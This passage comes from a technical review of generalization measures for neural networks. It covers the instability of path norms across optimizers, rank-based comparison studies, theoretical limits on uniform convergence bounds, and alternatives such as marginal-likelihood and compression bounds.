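Zhang and Louis acknowledge that a low score alone does not make a measure useful. The parameter count has a perfect score because nothing that happens during training, including memorization, can change it.

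### Whether sensitivity to the optimizer is a fault

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, since different optimizers select different functions from the many that fit the data. A measure that did not reflect this would leave out one cause of generalization. They agree that a measure should detect changes that matter for predictions, but they criticize measures that change greatly when the predictions and the test error stay the same. To separate the two cases, they recommend comparing networks at matched points in training, such as the first epoch with no training errors, or using the rescaling construction.

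Among their experiments, only the construction guarantees that the function stays the same. Two networks that each have 10% test error can disagree on as many as 20% of the test images. Stopping both once they fit the training set ensures matching predictions only on the training images. The three path-norm curves also came from runs without early stopping, although Zhang reports that the stopping rule made no significant qualitative difference.

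A measure that is sensitive to the choice of optimizer may be useful to a researcher who wants to know how the optimizer changes the learned function. But if the aim is to predict test error, two networks with the same test error should receive similar values even if they make different mistakes. On the original MNIST images, the best-accuracy checkpoint of ResNet-50 had a test error of 2.5% with SGD and 1.4% with Adam. The path norm ranked the two networks correctly, but it was about 135,000 times higher for SGD, while the test error was less than twice as high.

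Most large comparisons judge a measure by how it ranks networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) found a positive rank correlation between the path norm and generalization for every type of hyperparameter it varied. Rank correlation ignores how far apart two values are, so the path norm could still have changed by very large amounts.

The scores only partly support another objection, that better versions of these measures already exist. Dividing the path norm by the margin reduced its spread only from 1.07 to 0.945, and the distance from initialization was less stable than the plain parameter norm. But the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms, combined over the layers, had a spread of only 0.135, or a factor of about 1.14. Multiplying a layer by a constant does not change this ratio, so much of the instability seems to come from the scale of the weights.

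### The suggested link to implicit bias

Zhang and Louis connect the path-norm curves to their theorem on linear regression, in which the growth of a norm depends on the implicit bias of training. They write that the optimizer and learning rate "may analogously shift" the implicit bias of ResNet-50, but they did not estimate an effective p for ResNet-50 or show that it changes with the learning rate.

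The theorem also cannot explain the steepest curve. When the number of inputs grows with n, it predicts that a norm eventually grows or levels off. If a norm does not fall, then dividing it by √n gives a curve that drops by a factor of at most 22 between 100 and 50,000 images, but the observed drop is a factor of about 10,000. The formula for a fixed number of inputs does allow a norm to fall for a while, so the analogy could still hold in some form. A direct test would be to vary the initial weight scale in a deep network, as Zhang and Louis did in diagonal linear networks, and check whether the trends of several norms change together.

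### Proposed checks for new measures

Zhang and Louis want researchers who propose a measure to test it for fragility and report the results. They recommend several tests.

- **Learning curves:** plot the measure and the test error against n for more than one optimizer and learning rate.
- **Drift:** report the epoch at which the network first fits all its training data, and the slope of the measure against training time after that epoch, with both on logarithmic scales.
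- **Changing the optimizer:** save the network just after it has fitted its data, continue with a different optimizer, and see whether the drift reverses while the test error stays the same.
- **Harder data:** randomize some of the labels, or move from MNIST to FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and check that the measure responds as the test error does.
- **Rescaling:** lengthen the weights of a scale-invariant network without changing its function.

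They also advise reporting several measures at once, including at least one that depends on the function a network computes instead of its weights, such as the marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis. They give no threshold at which a measure fails. For norms, the rescaling test takes the least work, because one can multiply a trained network's weights and recompute the measure without retraining. The learning-curve test takes the most work, because each combination of optimizer, learning rate, n and seed requires another trained network. It is also the only one of these tests that directly shows whether a norm has the right trend as the training set grows.

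## What large comparisons of the measures found

The path-norm curves for ResNet-50 show that a measure can fail, but they cover too few training recipes to show how often. Larger studies train hundreds or thousands of networks and check how well each measure ranks them by generalization. The first of these studies appeared in 2019, and its scoring method is still in use.

### Scoring a measure by rank

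These studies treat the measures as diagnostics and use only how each measure ranks the networks. The usual score is Kendall's tau. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalization gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. Tau is the average over all pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and a measure unrelated to the gap scores about 0. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

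Suppose we train four networks, using two depths and two batch sizes.

| Network | Depth | Batch size | Generalization gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 | 20% | 9 |
| B | 2 | 128 | 22% | 8 |
| C | 8 | 32 | 12% | 4 |
| D | 8 | 128 | 14% | 3 |

The measure orders four of the six pairs correctly and two incorrectly (A with B, and C with D), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. All four correct pairs compare a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure misorders both pairs of networks with equal depth.

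When each hyperparameter is scored separately, tau is 1 for the pairs that differ only in depth (A with C, and B with D) and −1 for the pairs that differ only in batch size. The average of these two values, written Ψ, is 0.

Even a high Ψ can be misleading, because changing a hyperparameter may affect the measure and the gap separately. The conditional-independence test is meant to detect this. It calculates how much knowing which of two networks has the higher measure helps predict which has the larger gap, when the values of up to two hyperparameters are already known for both networks. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the final score is the lowest result over all choices of those hyperparameters. The score doesn't show whether a higher measure goes with a larger or a smaller gap. For the two pairs of equal depth in the example, the result would be 1, because a prediction that is always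 wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

Dziugaite and colleagues object that more than two hyperparameters may affect both the measure and the gap, in which case the test score can reflect the influence of those hyperparameters rather than a direct link between the two. Fixing all the hyperparameters would not help, because every measure would then score zero.

### The 2019 comparison of image networks

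Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues introduced Ψ and the conditional-independence test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 using every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (randomly turning off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. This gave 3⁷, or 2,187, networks. Five repetitions and a run on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

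Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached 0.01. Fewer than 5% of the networks failed to reach this target. If every network had instead trained for a fixed number of epochs, some would have fitted their training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the difference in their generalization gaps.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the norms. The last two columns contain the scores for pairs that differ only in depth or only in batch size.

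| Measure | Tau | Ψ | Depth only | Batch size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, measured from zero | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.262 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 | −0.909 | −0.464 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.297 | 0.117 | −0.909 | 0.440 |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | 0.236 |
| Frobenius distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.317 |
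| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.252 |

The path norm did best of these, ordering about 69% of all pairs correctly, but much of this comes from depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would have a tau of 0.362, almost the same as the path norm's. The Ψ of that depth-only measure would be only 0.11, so the path norm contains more information than depth alone. For the other six hyperparameters, the path norm's average score was 0.21, which corresponds to ordering about 60% of the pairs correctly.

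Reversing the spectral bound's ranking would have made it a better predictor of the gap. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection, but their products of norms were larger. Jiang and colleagues also tried combining the layers differently, by taking the L-th root of the squared product, where L is the number of layers, and multiplying it by L. This cannot change the order of networks with equal depth, so the scores for the other six hyperparameters stayed the same. But the depth score for the spectral norms changed from −0.909 to 0.909, and their tau rose from −0.559 to 0.102. For Frobenius norms, tau rose from −0.297 to 0.418, higher than the path norm's. Much of the difference between the norms in the table therefore comes from the formula for combining the layers.

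The batch-size scores have a different explanation. Smaller batches tended to give smaller gaps but larger spectral norms and distances from initialization, a pattern Nagarajan and Kolter had also seen on MNIST. Dropout usually reduced the gap too, yet distance from initialization scored −0.833 on dropout and the spectral bound scored −0.762. Distance from initialization still had a negative correlation among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay's pull towards zero does not fully explain why this measure did worse than distance from zero.

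The spectral bound measured from initialization had the highest score of all measures on the conditional-independence test (0.056), although it had the lowest tau (−0.576). Most of its information came from depth, and its score was much lower once depth was known.

The best measure overall was a form of sharpness, which describes how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. The researchers changed each weight by up to a fixed proportion of its size and looked for the largest proportion that kept the training error at or below 10%. A smaller proportion meant a sharper solution. Sharpness had a tau of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516. For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gaps after adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points gave a Ψ of 0.487.

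The seven hyperparameters did not include the training set size n. Within each dataset, all networks trained on the same number of images, and the formulas for the measures left out the division by √n. Including it would have multiplied every value by the same constant and left the rankings unchanged. A norm that grows as n² could therefore score as well in this study as one that does not grow with n. The path norm's tau of 0.373 is evidence about comparisons between architectures and training settings, but not about how the path norm changes as n grows.

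### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite and colleagues did vary the training set size. They trained similar convolutional networks on 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, with five learning rates, five depths and five widths. They trained each of the 1,000 resulting settings with ten random seeds, using SGD with momentum and no dropout or weight decay, and again stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01. They divided each of the 24 measures by √n.

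They also objected to averaging, because a theory that claims to explain generalization should work in every situation it covers. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as the same network trained on 12,500 and on 25,000 images. Ten seeds for each setting give 100 comparisons per pair. The sign error is the share of these comparisons in which the measure changes in the opposite direction to the gap, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Their main score is the highest sign error over all pairs of settings.

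Some differences in the generalization gap are too small to measure reliably with 10,000 test images, so the study filtered them out. This left 328 of the 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width.

Every measure had a worst-case sign error of 1, which means that each one incorrectly predicted the effect of at least one change of settings with all seeds. This is a severe standard because one such pair of settings among thousands is enough to fail a measure, and it doesn't distinguish measures that fail once from those that fail often. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported averages and the 90th percentile of the sign error across pairs.

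When only the training set grew, most measures correctly fell along with the generalization gap. The clearest exceptions were bounds based on Frobenius norms. The product of these norms sometimes increased with more data, even after division by √n. This happened mostly in the shallowest and narrowest networks, which had two blocks of three convolutional layers each. Their narrowness may be the reason, because Nagarajan and Kolter found that growth in Frobenius norms becomes visible only when n is large compared with the width. Dziugaite and colleagues gave no such examples for spectral or path norms. They noted that average sign errors were usually low and could have hidden the failures they found.

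For example, suppose a measure correctly predicts the effect of more data in 95 of 100 pairs of settings and is always wrong in the other five. Its average sign error is 0.05, or a Ψ of 0.9, which would be excellent in any of these studies. But if those five pairs are the ones with narrow networks, its predictions for narrow networks are always wrong.

Norm-based measures did better than the rest when only the learning rate changed. The effects of changes in depth were hard to predict with any measure. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted them much better than a coin toss, even on average, whereas the path norm scored 0.934 for depth in the 2019 study. On SVHN alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth that remained after filtering. Path norms were also among the best measures in a separate test that used a linear formula to predict the size of the generalization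 gap. Spectral norms scored poorly on average in both studies.

The instability score of Zhang and Louis covers the pairs that Dziugaite and colleagues' filter removes, those with nearly equal test errors.

### How dividing by √n can earn a good score

A measure can pass the comparisons of training set size without containing information about what a network has learned. When divided by √n, the parameter count passes whenever the generalization gap falls with n, and so does any norm that grows more slowly than √n. The distance from initialization on MNIST would get a perfect score, although after this division it falls much more slowly than the test error.

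A measure also counts as successful if it falls far too steeply, as the path norm of ResNet-50 does under Adam at the lower learning rate.

When a collection contains networks trained on different amounts of data, the division can also hide errors in the other comparisons. One example is a collection with two widths and two training set sizes.

| Width | n | Generalization gap | Norm | Norm/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
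| Narrow | 10,000 | 30% | 10 | 0.100 |
| Wide | 10,000 | 28% | 11 | 0.110 |
| Narrow | 40,000 | 20% | 15 | 0.075 |
| Wide | 40,000 | 18% | 16 | 0.080 |

The raw norm orders every pair incorrectly, so its tau is −1. After division, it orders the four pairs with different training set sizes correctly and the two with the same size incorrectly, so tau rises to 0.33. The whole improvement comes from the training set size, n. Scoring one hyperparameter at a time gives the divided norm 1 for training set size and −1 for width. The average is 0, still higher than the raw norm's −1.

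The effect can be large. If equal numbers of networks are trained on each of four training set sizes, about three quarters of all pairs differ in n. If the generalization gap always shrinks as n grows, 1/√n alone has a tau of about 0.75, twice the path norm's score in the 2019 study. Dziugaite and colleagues avoided most of this problem by changing one hyperparameter at a time, but their overall averages still include comparisons between training set sizes. Reporting scores with and without the division shows how much it contributes.

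### Language models and the shape of the spectrum

In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) reported both versions. They trained 360 Transformers to translate German into English, using between 160,000 and 2.56 million sentence pairs, eight learning rates, and several widths and depths. They then compared 28 measures with the BLEU score, which is higher when a translation overlaps more with human translations.

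Language models usually do not fit their training data exactly, so their generalization gap differs from their test error. One network might have a training error of 5% and a test error of 15%, and another a training error of 20% and a test error of 22%. A measure that ranks gaps perfectly would rank the second network as better because its gap is much smaller, even though it makes more mistakes on new data.

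Yang and colleagues followed each network through training and calculated how well each measure tracked the generalization gap and the BLEU score, which measures translation quality. Most norm-based measures tracked the gap correctly, but many moved in the wrong direction for BLEU, rising as translations improved. This is probably because the weights and the gap grow during training while translations get better. Reversing the ranking would not reliably fix this, because norms had the opposite relation to test performance in some of the image experiments.

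Yang and colleagues had more success with measures of the spectrum's shape. For each weight matrix, they squared the singular values and fitted a curve to their distribution. One such curve is a power law, in which the frequency of a value x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means that very large values are more common relative to moderate ones. According to the theory behind these measures, training creates these heavy tails as the weights pick up correlations in the data, so a smaller α should indicate a better network. Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its norm but not α. The measures also require no data, which is useful when a company publishes a model's weights without its training set.

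In their results, when only the number of training sentences changed, several shape measures had rank correlations with BLEU close to 1 without any division by √n. The norms ranked the networks well only after that division, whether the target was BLEU or the gap. The shape measures therefore contained information about the amount of data that the raw norms either lacked or had in the wrong direction. But these are rank correlations over five training set sizes, so they do not show that the shape measures change at the right rate.

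Shape measures also failed in some cases. With very high learning rates, the trend across all networks was opposite to the trend within groups trained on the same amount of data, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Yang and colleagues also tested 51 published Transformers from families such as BERT and GPT-2, assuming that larger models in a family are better. Shape measures generally did better than norms on these models, but none had a particularly strong correlation. In a set of small BERT models, one of the leading shape measures from the translation experiments ranked shallower networks higher, although deeper ones were better.

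Theorists have also begun to use the spectrum in bounds for Transformers. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) combines spectral norms with sums of singular values raised to a power between 0 and 2. One can choose the power after training, as in the low-rank bound of Ledent and colleagues.

### Comparisons from 2026

The 2019 study found that removing the norm from measures that combined it with sharpness made little difference to their scores, even though PAC-Bayes theory suggests combining the two. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspected that the fixed formula for combining them was the reason. To avoid using a formula, they compared only pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and a lower norm, and counted how often that network still had the larger generalization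 gap. With random rankings, this would happen about half the time.

The table gives the contradiction rates with sharpness measured as the average rise in training loss after fairly large random changes to the weights. Cheng and colleagues adjusted the path norm and the spectral product for depth by taking a root.

| Norm combined with sharpness | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Four architectures together |
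|---|---|---|
| Function norm | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | 3.0% | 29.9% |
| Path norm | 8.6% | 36.8% |
| Product of spectral norms | 14.0% | 28.2% |

All three weight norms did much worse when the comparison included several architectures. With sharpness measured for extremely small weight changes, their contradiction rates in the mixed collection rose to 62–71%, worse than chance. The function norm remained reliable in both cases. It measures the size of a network's scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average score. Different weights that compute the same function therefore always have the same function norm.

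Part of the function norm's success may come from how Cheng and colleagues defined the gap, as the difference between test and training loss rather than between error rates. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 2 changes no predictions, but it doubles the function norm and, under cross-entropy, increases the loss on misclassified test examples. A network with larger scores can therefore have a larger gap in loss without making more mistakes. The function norm also did not work well for a wide residual network without batch normalization, where its contradiction rate was about 31%.

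Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, applied both Ψ and the sign error to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images. Measures that predicted the gap well on ordinary test images did not necessarily do so on altered ones. Sharpness and measures based on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input were among the most useful for choosing a network, but the results depended on the architecture. Nakai and colleagues also warn that the network with the smallest gap can have lower accuracy on both the training and test images.

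Sharpness looks less reliable than it did in 2019. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between ordinary sharpness and the generalization gap when the language model GPT-2 was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. Cheng and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes used to measure sharpness often mattered more than the exact formula. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalization, a measure combining sharpness with the Frobenius norm of all weights had a contradiction rate of 49.5% when the changes were tiny and 3.4% when they were large.

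These newer studies cover more architectures and more kinds of test data than the 2019 comparison, but neither Cheng and colleagues nor Nakai and colleagues varied the sample size n.

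## Whether a better bound could follow the learning curve

The bounds that rose with n on MNIST all rely on uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close for every function in a class. In the same 2019 paper, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed learning problems in which no proof based on uniform convergence can succeed, however sharp it is. The proofs of the existing bounds are loose in many places, but tightening them may therefore not produce a bound that falls as the test error does. Later work has tried to establish which kinds of bound remain possible.

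### A dataset that the classifier gets entirely wrong

The main example is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a much larger number D of noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2u for the positive class and −2u for the negative class, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n and n is the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, unrelated to the label. Training starts with all weights at zero and adds each training input, multiplied by its label. After all n examples, the signal weights are 2n · u, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

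The table shows the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, for D = 10,000n. A positive total means that the prediction is right.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | typically within 0.3 of zero | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A new noise vector is unrelated to the noise weights, so its contribution is close to zero. A training example's noise vector is part of the noise weights, so it contributes its squared length, which is about 32. Negating the vector changes that contribution to about −32, which overwhelms the signal. The classifier therefore misclassifies every example in the negated training set, even though it classifies almost every new example correctly.

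Gaussian noise has the same distribution after negation, so the negated dataset is exactly as likely as the original. Uniform convergence fails because of this symmetry. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can exclude a share δ of all possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier in the class. Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as possible by including only the classifiers that training returns on the remaining datasets, all of which can have a test error below some tiny ε. If δ is less than 1/4, at least one remaining dataset has a negated version that also remains. The classifier trained on that dataset has a test error of at most ε but an error of 1 on the negated version, so the bound cannot be smaller than 1 − ε.

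The usual linear norm bound is no better here. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about √32, and the training margin is about 36. Without its constant, the bound is 6√n · √32 / (36√n), or about 0.94 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that several ways of avoiding this result do not work. A bound that gives each classifier its own value, as norm bounds do, fails for the same reason. Raising the margin threshold γ does not help, because the share of training examples below the threshold and the guarantee then add up to at least 1/2. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the test error from one side only, but the usual ways of applying them to a single network reintroduce the two-sided requirement. For one of these methods, the theorem implies that the bound cannot fall below roughly 0.22 in such examples, which is far above the true error but not vacuous.

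The example is artificial in a way that matters for learning curves, because each n comes with a different problem. As n grows, the signal gets shorter and the number of noise coordinates, D, has to increase. If D stayed fixed, the test error would eventually rise with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter call this a minor artefact and sketch a version in which the classifier has to estimate the signal direction, so its error falls as 1/√n if D is large enough. They also give an example that needs far fewer noise coordinates, on the order of ln n. In that example, training changes only the output weights of an infinitely wide network with exponential units.

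### Two spheres and a ReLU network

The next example, which is closer to ordinary training, uses points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell which sphere a point is on, using SGD with batches of 64 and the same margin target as on MNIST. As the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 points, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5).

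They then moved every training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and switched its label. Points on both spheres are uniformly distributed, so the moved dataset is as likely as the original. The network misclassified all of it at every training set size. Two-dimensional slices through the input space show that this happens because the decision boundary bulges so far near a training point that the closest point on the other sphere falls on the same side. Near a new point, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres.

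When the outer sphere has radius 2, SGD learns to separate the spheres perfectly, including the moved points, so the argument no longer applies. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the boundary is still intricate in that case, but not enough to reach the other sphere, though their reasoning is informal. The effect also requires a network that is large relative to the training set.

These examples and the MNIST measurements do not prove that norms and margins cannot explain deep learning. The proofs cover only the linear classifier and the exponential network, and the argument for the ReLU network depends on an observation about one synthetic task. For deep networks in general, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale, which makes them generalize, but have many tiny fluctuations around the training points, which cause uniform convergence to fail.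 Nobody has shown that an image classifier trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 fails on an entire dataset that was as likely to be drawn as its training set.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that the failure is also in a harmless direction. The good classifier does badly on an unlucky dataset, so its training error there would make it look worse than it is. A guarantee of good performance only has to rule out the opposite case, a bad classifier that looks good on its training set. The theorem leaves open whether a purely one-sided argument could rule that out, although Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no simple way to make the existing tools one-sided.

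### Bounding a simpler predictor nearby

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor and apply it to a different one. They choose a surrogate, a predictor that is close to the trained one but less tied to the accidents of the training data. The generalization gap of the trained predictor is then the sum of three differences:

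- the test error of the trained predictor minus that of the surrogate
- the generalization gap of the surrogate
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained predictor

Only the second term needs uniform convergence. One has to control the other two by direct calculation.

For linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the training data once the label noise is removed. Its squared training error on the actual, noisy labels is the average squared noise, which is close to the noise variance σ². The first two terms go to zero under conditions identified by Bartlett and colleagues, which require the inputs to have very many directions of small variance. The gap of the trained predictor therefore approaches σ², the lowest squared test error any predictor can have. Negrea and colleagues originally claimed this under slightly weaker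 conditions but withdrew that claim after another researcher found an error.

Their second example is a simplified version of the problem with negated noise. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label shows whether at most half of the bits are ones. The trained classifier is wrong only on the flipped training set, which consists of its training inputs with every bit flipped, so its test error is tiny. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training example and averages over all the classifiers that different values of those bits could have produced. On average, this leaves the test error unchanged, while the error on the flipped set falls from 1 to about 2^(−k). For strings of 100 bits and 1,000 training examples, discarding 30 bits per example gives a bound of about 0.000013 on the expected gap of the original classifier.

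These arguments explain why a predictor generalizes, but a practitioner cannot evaluate them on a trained network. The regression surrogate requires labels without noise, which are not available in practice, and the surrogate for bit strings was designed for a classifier whose mistakes were known in advance. Negrea and colleagues do not construct a surrogate for a deep network.

### Norm bounds for predictors that fit the data exactly

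Restricting a norm bound to exact fits, as Zhou and colleagues did for linear regression, avoids the difficulty with the negated dataset. The classifier gets that dataset wrong, so the bound does not apply to that combination of classifier and dataset.

*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* proves such a guarantee for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Let T be the expected squared length of an input, leaving out a few strong signal directions. Up to a factor that approaches 1, every weight vector of length at most M that fits the training data exactly satisfies

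squared test error ≤ M² · T / n.

The shortest exact fit has a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T), where w* holds the true weights. If we use this length as M, the bound becomes

(σ + ‖w*‖ · √(T/n))².

The table gives values for σ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and T = 10, without the factors that approach 1.

| n | Limit on the norm | Bound on the test error | Bound minus the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
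| 100 | 4.2 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 101 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

The norm grows almost as fast as √n, but this growth comes from fitting the noise, which also keeps the test error above 1. The bound and the test error both settle at the noise variance.

This works only because the constant in front of M² · T / n is exactly 1. With a constant of 2, the bound would settle at twice the noise variance and would not show that the predictor approaches the best possible error. The bounds for deep networks contain far larger constants and logarithms, so they give no similar result. Even the linear theorem requires more than 40,000 examples before it applies, given a single signal direction, a failure probability of 1% and the largest value that the proof allows for one of its constants.

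The guarantee covers every exact fit with a small enough norm, not just the one with the smallest norm, which makes it better evidence that a small norm is responsible for generalization. It also extends to other norms, such as ℓ1. But the proof relies on Gaussian inputs, and the number of input dimensions must be much larger than n.

### What the trained model alone cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long proved a limit on bounds for the same kind of regression. Their result covers bounds on the excess error, which is the test error minus the noise. Such a bound may depend only on the trained model, n and the allowed probability of failure, and it must not get worse very quickly as n increases. It may use any function of the weights, including their norm, and its proof need not use uniform convergence. For suitable Gaussian data, the excess error of the shortest fit falls as 1/√n, but for most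 values of n, any such bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same distribution of trained models. In one, the inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat. In the other, they come from a finite list only a few times as long as the training set, so new examples often repeat training inputs. The model has memorized the noisy label of each input it saw once, and a repeat of that input comes with fresh noise, so the expected squared error on these repeats is twice the noise variance. When a training input occurs several times, the fit with the smallest norm depends only on the average of its labels, which Bartlett and Long use to match the two distributions of trained models. A bound that holds in the situation with repeats must be large, so it is also large in the situation without them, where the model predicts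 well.

Bartlett and Long's result does not contradict the bound for exact fits. As *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* explains, the bounds they exclude cannot use the fact that the training error is zero. Those bounds also cover only the error in excess of the noise, whereas the bound for exact fits includes the noise. Finally, the bound for exact fits assumes Gaussian inputs, which rules out a finite list of repeated inputs.

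Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound computed from the training set and the learned function, such as a margin bound, can be uniformly tight when the network is large relative to the data. A uniformly tight bound is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution.

Suppose, for example, that a training set contains half of a pool of images, and an algorithm returns a function that labels this half correctly. If the function also matches the true labels of the other half, its error is 0. If those true labels are coin tosses, the function gets about half of them wrong, which is an error of 1/4 over the whole pool. The training set and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error computed from them is off by at least 1/8 in one case. Gastpar and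 colleagues show that this problem affects a large share of the possible combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Including the algorithm in the bound only partly helps. An algorithm that does well on some distributions has to be biased toward certain functions, and it is often impossible to tell from the training data whether the true function is one of them. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with parity functions, which return whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so the algorithm's error is either 0 or 1/2. For the algorithms they study, any estimate of the error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 14%.

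Gastpar and colleagues count bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms among those that the theorem covers, but they acknowledge that others may disagree, or may not care about uniform tightness. Practitioners train on photographs with meaningful labels, and a bound could follow the learning curve there while being far too high for random labels. To do so, it would have to include some information about which labellings are likely. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the data or the algorithm explicitly.

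### A bound based on the probability of fitting the data

The bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis propose gets this information from the architecture. The marginal likelihood, P, is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights labels all n training examples correctly without any training. P is extremely small, but if randomly drawn networks tend to compute simple functions, it is much larger for labels that follow a simple rule than for random labels.

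The bound follows from a standard PAC-Bayes inequality. Take the distribution of functions under random weights as the prior, and restrict it to the functions that fit the training data. The divergence between the restricted distribution and the prior is ln(1/P), and the training error is zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

−ln(1 − test error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where the test error is an average over the functions that fit. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a version that holds with high probability for a single function drawn from this distribution. For example, if P is e^(−1,000), n is 10,000 and δ is 0.01, the test error is at most 9.7%.

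This bound can follow a learning curve because, when the test error is small, ln(1/P) grows by roughly that error with each new example. Each example multiplies P by the probability that a random function that fits the earlier examples also gets the new one right. If the error falls as n^(−b), with b below 1, ln(1/P) grows as n^(1−b), and dividing by n gives a bound proportional to n^(−b). By this rough calculation, the bound exceeds the error by a factor of about 1/(1 − b), or 1.75 for the exponent of 0.43 measured on MNIST. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that the bound is optimal up to a constant factor for large n if the learning curve follows a power law.

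Random labels show the contrast with parameter counting. With two equally likely classes, a function that fits the first n labels has an even chance of fitting the next, so P roughly halves with each example. The bound then stays near 1/2 for every n, as the test error does.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound with 19 architectures, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on five image datasets and a range of training set sizes. The bound was below 1 and fairly close to the measured error. It followed the slopes of the learning curves closely enough to estimate their exponents, and it reflected differences between architectures, such as whether they used max-pooling or average-pooling. They see promising signs that the bound can be computed efficiently and with full rigor, but consider the question open.

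The bound does not contain the trained weights, so it cannot reflect the choice of optimizer. Two networks that fit the same data, one trained with SGD and the other with Adam, receive the same value even if one predicts better. The bound also does not capture the effect of width, so it is useless for comparing training recipes. It does avoid a problem that Zhang and Louis found with the path norm, which can vary by orders of magnitude between networks with similar test error. Applying the bound to a trained network also assumes that training selects functions with roughly the probabilities they have under random weights. The bound would not change if someone deliberately trained a network to fit the training set and fail on other data.

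### Compressing the network

Compression offers another way to avoid norms. If a network fits the training data and someone can describe it in k bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 50,000 training examples, a network with a million 32-bit weights gets a bound of about 444. If the network could be compressed to 10,000 bits and still fit the data, the bound would be 0.14.

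The slope again depends on the numerator. If the compressed size does not change with n, the bound falls as 1/n on every dataset, steeper even than the uninformative slope of −1/2. For the bound to fall as fast as the test error on MNIST, the compressed size would have to grow as n^0.57, or about 24-fold when the training set becomes 256 times as large. Random labels take roughly one bit per example in a two-class problem, so the compressed size grows in proportion to n and the bound does not fall. The closely related marginal-likelihood bound adds up the probabilities of all functions that fit the data, whereas a description length corresponds to the probability of just one. For the same prior, the marginal-likelihood bound is therefore no larger, apart from minor terms.

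Arora and colleagues developed the best-known bound of this kind for deep networks in 2018, as Valle-Pérez and Louis recount in their review. If the effects of small changes to the weights do not grow much through the layers, a network with fewer weights can replace the original. The bound was lower than others at the time and fell during training along with the true error, but it was still vacuous.

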